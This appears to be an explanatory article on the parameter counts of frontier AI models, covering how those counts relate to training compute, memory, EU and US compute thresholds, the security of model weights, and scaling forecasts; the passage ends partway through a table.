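# The parameter counts of frontier AI models: why they matter for compute governance and forecasting, and what public evidence can establish

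## What a parameter count is and how it relates to compute and memory

The parameter count of an AI model is the number of learned values, also called weights, that make up the model. A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very long list of these values. A short program multiplies and adds them to turn an input text into an output. Training starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts the next piece of a text well. The parameter count is the oldest measure of a model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and the largest models that anyone could download in 2026 have between one and three trillion.

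The parameter counts of the strongest current models, called frontier models, are mostly secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish them for their leading models, and the 1.8 trillion that commentators often give for GPT-4 is not official. Outsiders estimate them anyway because a model's size helps determine how much computation its training took, what it costs to run and how large a file a thief would have to copy. These estimates rely on a few simple formulas, and it is easy to get a badly wrong result by using the wrong kind of parameter count.

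### Tokens, parameters and experts

Language models read and write text in tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often a word or part of one. The number of tokens per word depends on the vocabulary and the language. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments at OpenAI on mostly English web text, whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

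DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because anyone can download this open-weight model and count its parameters. The model represents each token as a row of 7,168 numbers and passes it through 61 layers, each of which multiplies the row by several matrices. Each entry in a matrix is one parameter, so a single 7,168 by 2,048 matrix has 14.7 million parameters.

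A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses all its matrices for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, uses only some. In 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, most of each layer's parameters are in 257 separate blocks called experts. One expert in each of these layers processes every token. The layer scores the other 256 on how well each suits the token, runs the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. It doesn't use the remaining 248 for that token, but it may use them for the next one.

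A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count, which covers every parameter it stores, and an active parameter count, which covers only those it uses to process any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3.

The technical report and the layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) give the dimensions from which both figures can be calculated. Each expert consists of three 7,168 by 2,048 matrices, or 44 million parameters. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts total 656 billion parameters, about 98% of the model. The rest are mainly in the attention matrices (used to relate each token to the text before it), three dense layers and two vocabulary tables. The active count includes only nine experts per layer, which total 23 billion parameters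 across the 58 layers. Attention adds 11 billion, and the smaller components bring the sum to just under 37 billion.

Parameter counts also differ in what they include. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary tables, known as embeddings, while the DeepMind researchers who revised their results two years later counted all parameters. The choice matters for small models. In a model with 12 layers, a width of 768 and the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, the table would add 39 million parameters to the other 85 million. In DeepSeek-V3, the two tables are 0.3% of the total, so including them makes little difference for models of that size.

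### From parameters to computation

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Kaplan and colleagues set out the method of counting them that the field still uses. When a token passes through a matrix, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model on one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

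Kaplan and colleagues worked with dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model the experts that a token skips take part in no multiplication, so the count that belongs in the formulas is the active one:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

Inference means running the finished model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

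6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using the total parameter count instead of the active count in the same formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 18. The European Union's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two results, so this mistake would wrongly place the model above the threshold.

DeepSeek's reported training time shows that the smaller figure, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is right. According to the technical report, the main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At the smaller figure, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, which is plausible. The larger figure would require about 6,200 trillion, which is more than an H800 can perform at its peak.

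The formulas are approximations that omit, among other things, the computation needed to compare each new token with the text before it, which is part of attention. This computation grows with the length of the text, whatever the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because their texts were mostly 1,024 tokens long. By their formula, in a conventional model as wide as DeepSeek-V3, it equals the computation estimated from the parameter count at about 86,000 tokens. Many models of 2026 accept a million tokens. At such lengths, compute also depends heavily on the model's design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek series, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the FLOP per token of its predecessor V3.2 at a million tokens of context, even though it has more active parameters. For long inputs, 2 FLOP per active parameter is therefore a lower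 bound on the compute per token.

The training formula also leaves out the compute used to produce the tokens a model learns from. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) observed that laboratories were growing more interested in training on text that other models had generated using considerable compute. A developer can use a lot of compute this way without increasing the model's parameter count or the number of tokens it is trained on.

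### From parameters to memory

Memory depends on the other count. Any token may call on any expert, so a server has to keep all of them at hand:

storage ≈ total parameters × bytes per parameter

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 take up 1.34 terabytes. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* gives 1,250 gigabytes, which is the same amount in binary gigabytes of 2^30 bytes. Running the model takes additional memory for the text being processed.

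Developers can shrink the file by quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits and accepting some rounding. The number of parameters stays the same. Amazon published its open-weight model Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, at three levels of precision, and the file sizes listed in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* follow the formula closely:

| Bits per parameter | Formula | Published file |
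|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.2 TB | 2.22 TB |
| 8 | 1.1 TB | 1.17 TB |
| 4 | 0.55 TB | 0.626 TB |

Lower-precision files are somewhat larger than the parameter count multiplied by the bits per parameter, because these formats also store scaling factors and developers tend to keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Smaller files also need less hardware. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives the minimum as 16 GPUs (the chips that run such models) for the 16-bit version and four GPUs of a recent Nvidia type for the 4-bit version.

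A model's parameter count can't be worked out from its size in memory without knowing the precision of its weights. A model that occupies 626 gigabytes could have about 310 billion parameters at 16 bits or 1.25 trillion at 4 bits. Mixed precision makes the estimate harder still. In the released version of V4-Pro, for example, DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8. Users can convert a released model to 4 bits to fit it onto cheaper machines, but some developers now use 4-bit storage from the start. The Beijing company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights in the later stages and released it that way, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At that precision, its 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 needs at 16 bits with a quarter of the parameters.

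### Why training compute does not reveal size

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from the chips used and how long they ran. To work out the parameter count from that estimate, they also need the number of training tokens, which developers of closed models usually keep secret as well.

The rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from research on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) instead found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, based on over 400 models trained at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. It estimated that a model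 with one billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, and a model with one trillion on 21.2 trillion.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the prediction. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, barely one per parameter. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This was good evidence that the models of the time were too big for their data, though, as they acknowledged, they had compared only one pair of models at that scale.

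If every developer followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, one could calculate a model's parameter count from its training compute. Compute would equal 6 × 20 × N², or 120 × N², where N is the parameter count. For DeepSeek-V3, this method gives 165 billion parameters, which is more than four times the model's actual active count and about a quarter of its actual total.

Developers have good reason to train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends. The rule is optimal only for minimizing prediction error with a fixed amount of training compute, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and it leaves out the compute used to run the model afterward. Processing a token for a user takes a third as much compute as training on one. Running a model has therefore taken as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens for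 users as it was trained on (about 44 trillion for DeepSeek-V3). A popular model can process many more than that, and a smaller model uses less compute on each one.

Erdil attributed the change mainly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He gave the example of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, which stayed the same size from Llama 2 to Llama 3 while its training compute grew. He also noted that developers had learned to distil large models, which means training a small model to match a large one's performance. Finally, he pointed to models that reason at length before they answer, which produce many more tokens per reply and so make cheap tokens more valuable.

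The ratio of training tokens to active parameters has risen a lot since then. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. According to the figures in *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro was trained on about 670, and the smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, on about 2,500. Per total parameter, the ratios for DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro are 22 and 21, close to the old rule. This looks like a coincidence, because the rule came from dense models, and V4-Flash, from the same developer and trained on nearly the same amount of data as V4-Pro, has a ratio of 113.

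### Sizes of the largest open models

Open-weight models give outsiders known parameter counts against which to check an estimation method. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, and its model card (DeepSeek, 2026) lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which describes the model from its released configuration, ranks it as the largest open-weight release up to that point. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, and Gerke gives its active count as about 49 billion in *Large 4*. Mint gives 55 billion active parameters for Ergo.

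| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | about 49 billion | about 20 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 20 |

V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 do about the same amount of parameter arithmetic per token, but at equal precision V4-Pro needs about 1.6 times as much memory. Measuring only the arithmetic per token would therefore not distinguish them. Across the five models, the ratio of total to active parameters ranges from 18 to 33, so knowing the exact active count would still leave the total uncertain by a factor of nearly two. Closed models could fall outside that range.

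## Where model size enters AI law and the security of model weights

Most laws on frontier AI apply to a model based on the compute used to train it. The parameter count usually matters only indirectly, as one of the numbers a developer can use to calculate that compute. The European Union's AI Act is a partial exception, because it also mentions parameters in their own right and requires developers to document them. Security teams care about the size of a model's file, which depends on its total parameters, because it affects how long a thief needs to copy the model.

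### Compute and parameters in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation, although those that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from this requirement. Providers of models with "systemic risk" cannot use that exemption and must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

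Which level applies depends largely on training compute. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that put it in the upper level if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model there by its own decision.

The Act first mentions the number of parameters in its preamble. *Recital 98*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Annex XIII lists the criteria that the Commission must consider when it designates a model as having systemic risk. The number of parameters is criterion (a) in Mishcon de Reya's copy, *Annex XIII*, ahead of the data and the training compute. The annex sets no minimum number, so a large parameter count can support a designation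 but doesn't trigger one. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to include the model's architecture and number of parameters, along with the compute used for training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replace the billion-parameter figure with a compute threshold for identifying general-purpose models. The indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. The Commission reasons that training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples, so a single threshold accounts for both. It also considers compute reasonably easy for providers to estimate, though it calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

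Two anonymous models in the guidelines' annex show why the choice between a parameter threshold and a compute threshold matters. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The other has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of a billion parameters would include only the first model, while the compute threshold includes only the second.

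Mixture-of-experts models make total parameters an even worse guide to training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model whose training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters, but it uses only 49 billion of them for each token. It was trained on about 33 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of Llama's compute. Active parameter counts would rank these two models correctly, but a threshold based on them would still not account for the amount of training data.

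Parameters do have one advantage as a legal trigger, which is that anyone who holds a model's weights can count them. They can't tell from the weights alone how many tokens the developer trained on, so a regulator who wants to check a compute figure needs the developer's records.

### How providers estimate their compute

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They let providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as the providers believe the result is accurate within 30% and document their assumptions. The guidelines describe two methods in detail.

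The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, one model in the annex took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture method multiplies the number of operations in one forward and backward pass by the number of passes. For large dense language models, the European Commission lets providers estimate the total as 6 × parameters × tokens. This shortcut doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, whose providers have to count the operations each token goes through. Counting this way avoids the overestimate that came from using total parameters for DeepSeek-V3.

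A footnote about the shortcut seems to contain a mistake. It defines a dense model as large enough if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Any modern language model easily meets that condition, even with a context of a million tokens. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite applies the condition to the model's width, which is far smaller than its parameter count. A provider that trained extensively on very long texts could therefore meet the Commission's condition and still underestimate its compute.

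Because of the 30% margin, a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission therefore expects a provider whose estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute use. A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not finished, and report its estimate to two significant figures.

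For models that may have systemic risk, providers must add up the compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that updates the parameters. They must also count the compute used to generate private training data with a model, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. On a natural reading, this covers the many answers a model attempts during reinforcement learning, when developers reward successful attempts. Providers can leave out the compute for safety testing, failed experiments and training a larger "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one.

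These later stages can decide whether the law applies. The figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers only pre-training and is 3% below the 10^25 threshold, so fairly modest further training would take the model past it.

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

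### Changes in 2026

The EU revised the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed several duties for other AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as the National Law Review reported. The official consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to Article 51, so the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP.

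Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to meet their obligations, including the duty to document their models. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

An internal Commission note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and EU governments had called for an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

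### Thresholds in the United States

The first major American threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" also required at least tens of billions of parameters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

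California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, kept the 10^26 compute threshold and dropped the parameter criterion. The threshold explicitly includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

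New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of over $5 million. Later amendments brought the law close to California's.

| Law | Training compute | Mention of parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | One billion, in the preamble | In force |
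| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Criterion for designation | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | None | From January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Tens of billions | Revoked |

A federal executive order of June 2026 takes a different approach. It asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine certain models before release. The government selects these models using classified tests of their hacking abilities, and need not consider parameter counts or training compute. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

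### Who can find out a model's size

In Europe, authorities can obtain a company's own figures. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request a provider's technical documentation, and national authorities can ask the office to request it for them. Officials must keep confidential information secret.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what this documentation should look like. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic has signed it, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Signatories record a model's total number of parameters for the authorities, to at least two significant figures, and mark a size range that they share with companies that build products on the model.

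The top range in the code's form covers everything above one trillion parameters, so a closed model the size of Amazon's Ergo (1.1 trillion) would fall in the same range as one the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). The Act's *Annex XII* entitles these business customers to information on "the architecture and number of parameters", so the form's ranges are a rather loose interpretation of that duty.

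The public has no such right. The summary that providers must publish describes the training content, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing more. California's law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but the report must cover things like the release date, the languages and the intended uses. A developer can comply with both laws without ever publishing a parameter count.

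Journalists and independent researchers therefore have to estimate, as do most governments outside the EU unless they have legal powers of their own or the company cooperates. Their estimates are less precise than the AI Office's figures and harder to check. If the office doubts a figure, it can ask for the training logs, while an outsider can only look for another source of indirect evidence.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is the best-known public attempt by outsiders to identify which models exceed the regulator's threshold. Its researchers checked benchmark leaderboards, the most downloaded open models and new releases from the big developers. As of mid-2025, they thought 33 models had crossed the threshold and another 22 were probably below it, though they could not rule those out.

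Each entry has a confidence label. Nine of the 33 are "high-precision", 14 are "low-precision" and ten are "speculative". The high-precision estimates mostly come from a published parameter count and amount of training data, as with Llama 3.1 405B. None is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch used Anthropic's remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch gave no figure for o1 and o3, two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. It inferred from their likely starting point and OpenAI's computing resources that they were above the threshold.

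Where developers had published too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of that size can move a model across a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for instance, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25.

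Estimates like these can still be useful to a regulator. If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that may pose systemic risk. An outside estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for an undeclared model would be a good reason to request the documents, even if the estimate were off by a factor of two.

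### Objections to compute thresholds

Compute is a better trigger than parameters, but critics question whether it is a good one. Distillation is the clearest problem. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 20 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, all generated by a parent model with 100 billion active parameters. Training the small model takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the text takes another 4 × 10^24. The total is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, no matter how much compute was used to train the parent.

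One reply is that the parent model will usually be above the threshold, so its provider already has to assess its risks. This reply is weaker if the parent model belongs to another company, or if its developer never puts it on the market. The Commission could still designate the small model based on its capabilities, but it would first have to notice them. New York's original clause on distilled models dealt with the problem more directly.

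Reinforcement learning is less of a problem for the law, since both the EU and California count the compute it uses. This means a model can cross a threshold months after its release, so the European Commission treats all of a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The problem is harder for outsiders, because an estimate based on parameters and pre-training tokens leaves this compute out.

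A training compute threshold can't account for the computation a model uses while answering. A model that reasons for an hour may solve problems that it can't solve in a minute, although its training compute is the same. Defenders of thresholds can only reply that compute is just a first filter. The Act also allows for capability tests, and a provider can argue that its model isn't dangerous even though it exceeds the threshold.

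Compute thresholds are most valuable for rules that should apply during training, because a developer can work out its planned compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Once models exist, regulators could in principle skip the compute filter and test every one, as the American order of June 2026 does for hacking.

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute, so dangerous models may fall below it, while bigger budgets bring more ordinary models above it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, raised the second problem in November 2026 about a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said leading models were at around 10^27 and the rule would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*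 (2026).

Lawmakers can raise the threshold or add a second condition. The EU planned for raising it, since the European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change with technology. California added a revenue test, and Anthropic has proposed something similar for federal law. Its framework would cover a developer of very large models only if the developer's annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A spending test protects small companies, but it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

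### File size and the protection of weights

Anyone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, so several of the same laws deal with weight security. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report how they protected their weights, and California's law makes large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights.

The size of the file helps the defender. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes

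1.6 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 12,800 seconds,

or about 3.6 hours. If the developer limits outbound traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 15 days. The security team then has much longer to notice the transfer and stop it.

Only total parameters and precision matter in this calculation, so quantisation makes the weights faster to steal. At half a byte per parameter, the transfer time at 1 gigabit per second falls to 1.8 hours. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model that still works well.

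Such limits are practical because text takes up little space. At roughly four bytes per token, 1.6 terabytes is as much data as 400 billion tokens of English. Researchers have little reason to send that much out of a cluster, but a popular chatbot might send that much to its users. A limit on the whole service would therefore be too high to protect the weights, so the developer needs tighter limits on the individual systems that hold them.

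Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of its stricter ASL-3 security standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. It explained that because the weights are large, capping outbound traffic helps even against an attacker who has already broken into its systems. The standard also requires two people to approve access to the weights.

A bandwidth cap is only one layer of protection, since it does nothing to stop someone from walking out with the weights on a storage drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways attackers might get at a model's weights and defines five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

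Developers were still working on the security of model weights in late 2026. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, partly to strengthen the protection of its weights, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also called for stronger measures against distillation, in which a competitor uses a model's answers to imitate it. A large file size doesn't protect against distillation, because the competitor doesn't need to copy the weights.

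## What forecasters infer from model size

Forecasters use model size to extrapolate how good future models will be, to work out why new models beat old ones, and to calculate how many copies of a model a company could run. An error in the parameter count distorts some of these calculations much more than others.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results. The best-known formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

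loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the third by 18%.

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but the extra training text lowers it by 0.088.

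A forecaster can predict a future model's loss by putting its planned size and amount of training data into the formula. But such predictions can extrapolate far beyond the evidence. According to the discussion under Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a forum post on future model sizes, the experiments behind a newer scaling law called Farseer used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Nesov puts the largest training runs of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, over 400,000 times more. Loss is also hard to translate into abilities. A forecaster who knows that loss will fall by 0.05 still doesn't know whether the model can fix a bug in a large program.

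### The trend in frontier model size

Extrapolating model size worked well for several years. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. If the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 is right, size grew another tenfold over the next two years and nine months. At that rate, the largest models would have had nearly 8 trillion parameters by December 2024.

Erdil argued that month that frontier models had instead become much smaller. He estimated from the price and speed of the services that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. He warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two, but even twice his estimate would be less than a quarter of GPT-4's supposed size.

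He didn't expect the shrinkage to last. Developers could switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's only once, and demand was unlikely to jump again as it had after ChatGPT. Very small models probably had limits that better training data couldn't remove. Hardware was also improving. He expected larger models to make better use of a big inference budget because they would stay coherent over longer texts. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

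The companies haven't published their models' sizes, so outsiders can't properly score Erdil's forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 alongside its scenario of rapid AI progress, assumed that Orion, the model OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, was equivalent to a dense model with 2 trillion parameters. If correct, that figure would support Erdil's forecast. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. If its ratio of total to active parameters is between 18 and 33, as in the large open models, the total could be from 0.9 to 9.9 trillion, a range that includes GPT-4's supposed size.

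Reports of much larger models reappeared in 2026, although the public evidence for them is thin. A commenter on the forum post *Reevaluating AI 2027* cited a claim by Elon Musk that Anthropic's Opus has 5 trillion parameters, and assumed 10 trillion for Claude Mythos 5. Nesov also estimated about 10 trillion for the largest models of 2026, mainly from the memory of the servers that run them and the available training compute. These estimates share assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence. If they are right, frontier models are now five or six times as large as GPT-4.

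Nesov's forecast for 2028 shows how misleading total size can be as a measure of progress. He expects models with 240 trillion parameters that year, 24 times as many as in 2026. Scaling up an unchanged design that much, with proportionally more training data, would take 576 (24²) times the compute. He expects only 15 times as much, partly because the 2028 model would use one thirtieth of its parameters for each token instead of an eighth, and partly because developers would run short of text. After allowing for both, he estimates that the step from 2026 to 2028 is worth perhaps 20 times more compute, and compares it to the step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.

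### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each numbered GPT with roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that trend, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that training GPT-5 very likely took less compute than training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

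Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training, the stage in which developers train a model that can already predict text to do tasks. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, which made extra post-training very valuable. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training to the same performance. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

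OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, with competitors like Anthropic ahead in coding. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

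The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tested whether the episode proved that scaling had stopped working, as many people believed. It fitted benchmark scores to pre-training compute for eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. It then predicted how far GPT-4.5 should have improved on GPT-4 with ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. This suggests that extra scale still improved models as much as it used to, and that OpenAI had simply found a cheaper way to improve them.

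In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because it expected post-training to require a lot of compute fairly soon. On one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of total training compute would match pre-training in eight months.

### Scale or better methods

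When a new model scores higher than an old one, forecasters try to separate the gain due to more resources from the gain due to better methods. The split affects how much progress they expect if spending on chips slows. Errors in estimates of model size matter most for this calculation, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are an example.

OpenAI released the two models 14 months apart, and they scored 86% and 87% on MMLU. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, the number needed for this score fell at a rate that depends heavily on the size of GPT-4o:

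| Assumed size of GPT-4o | GPT-4 ÷ GPT-4o | Implied reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 18 | 12-fold |
| 200 billion | 9 | 6.6-fold |
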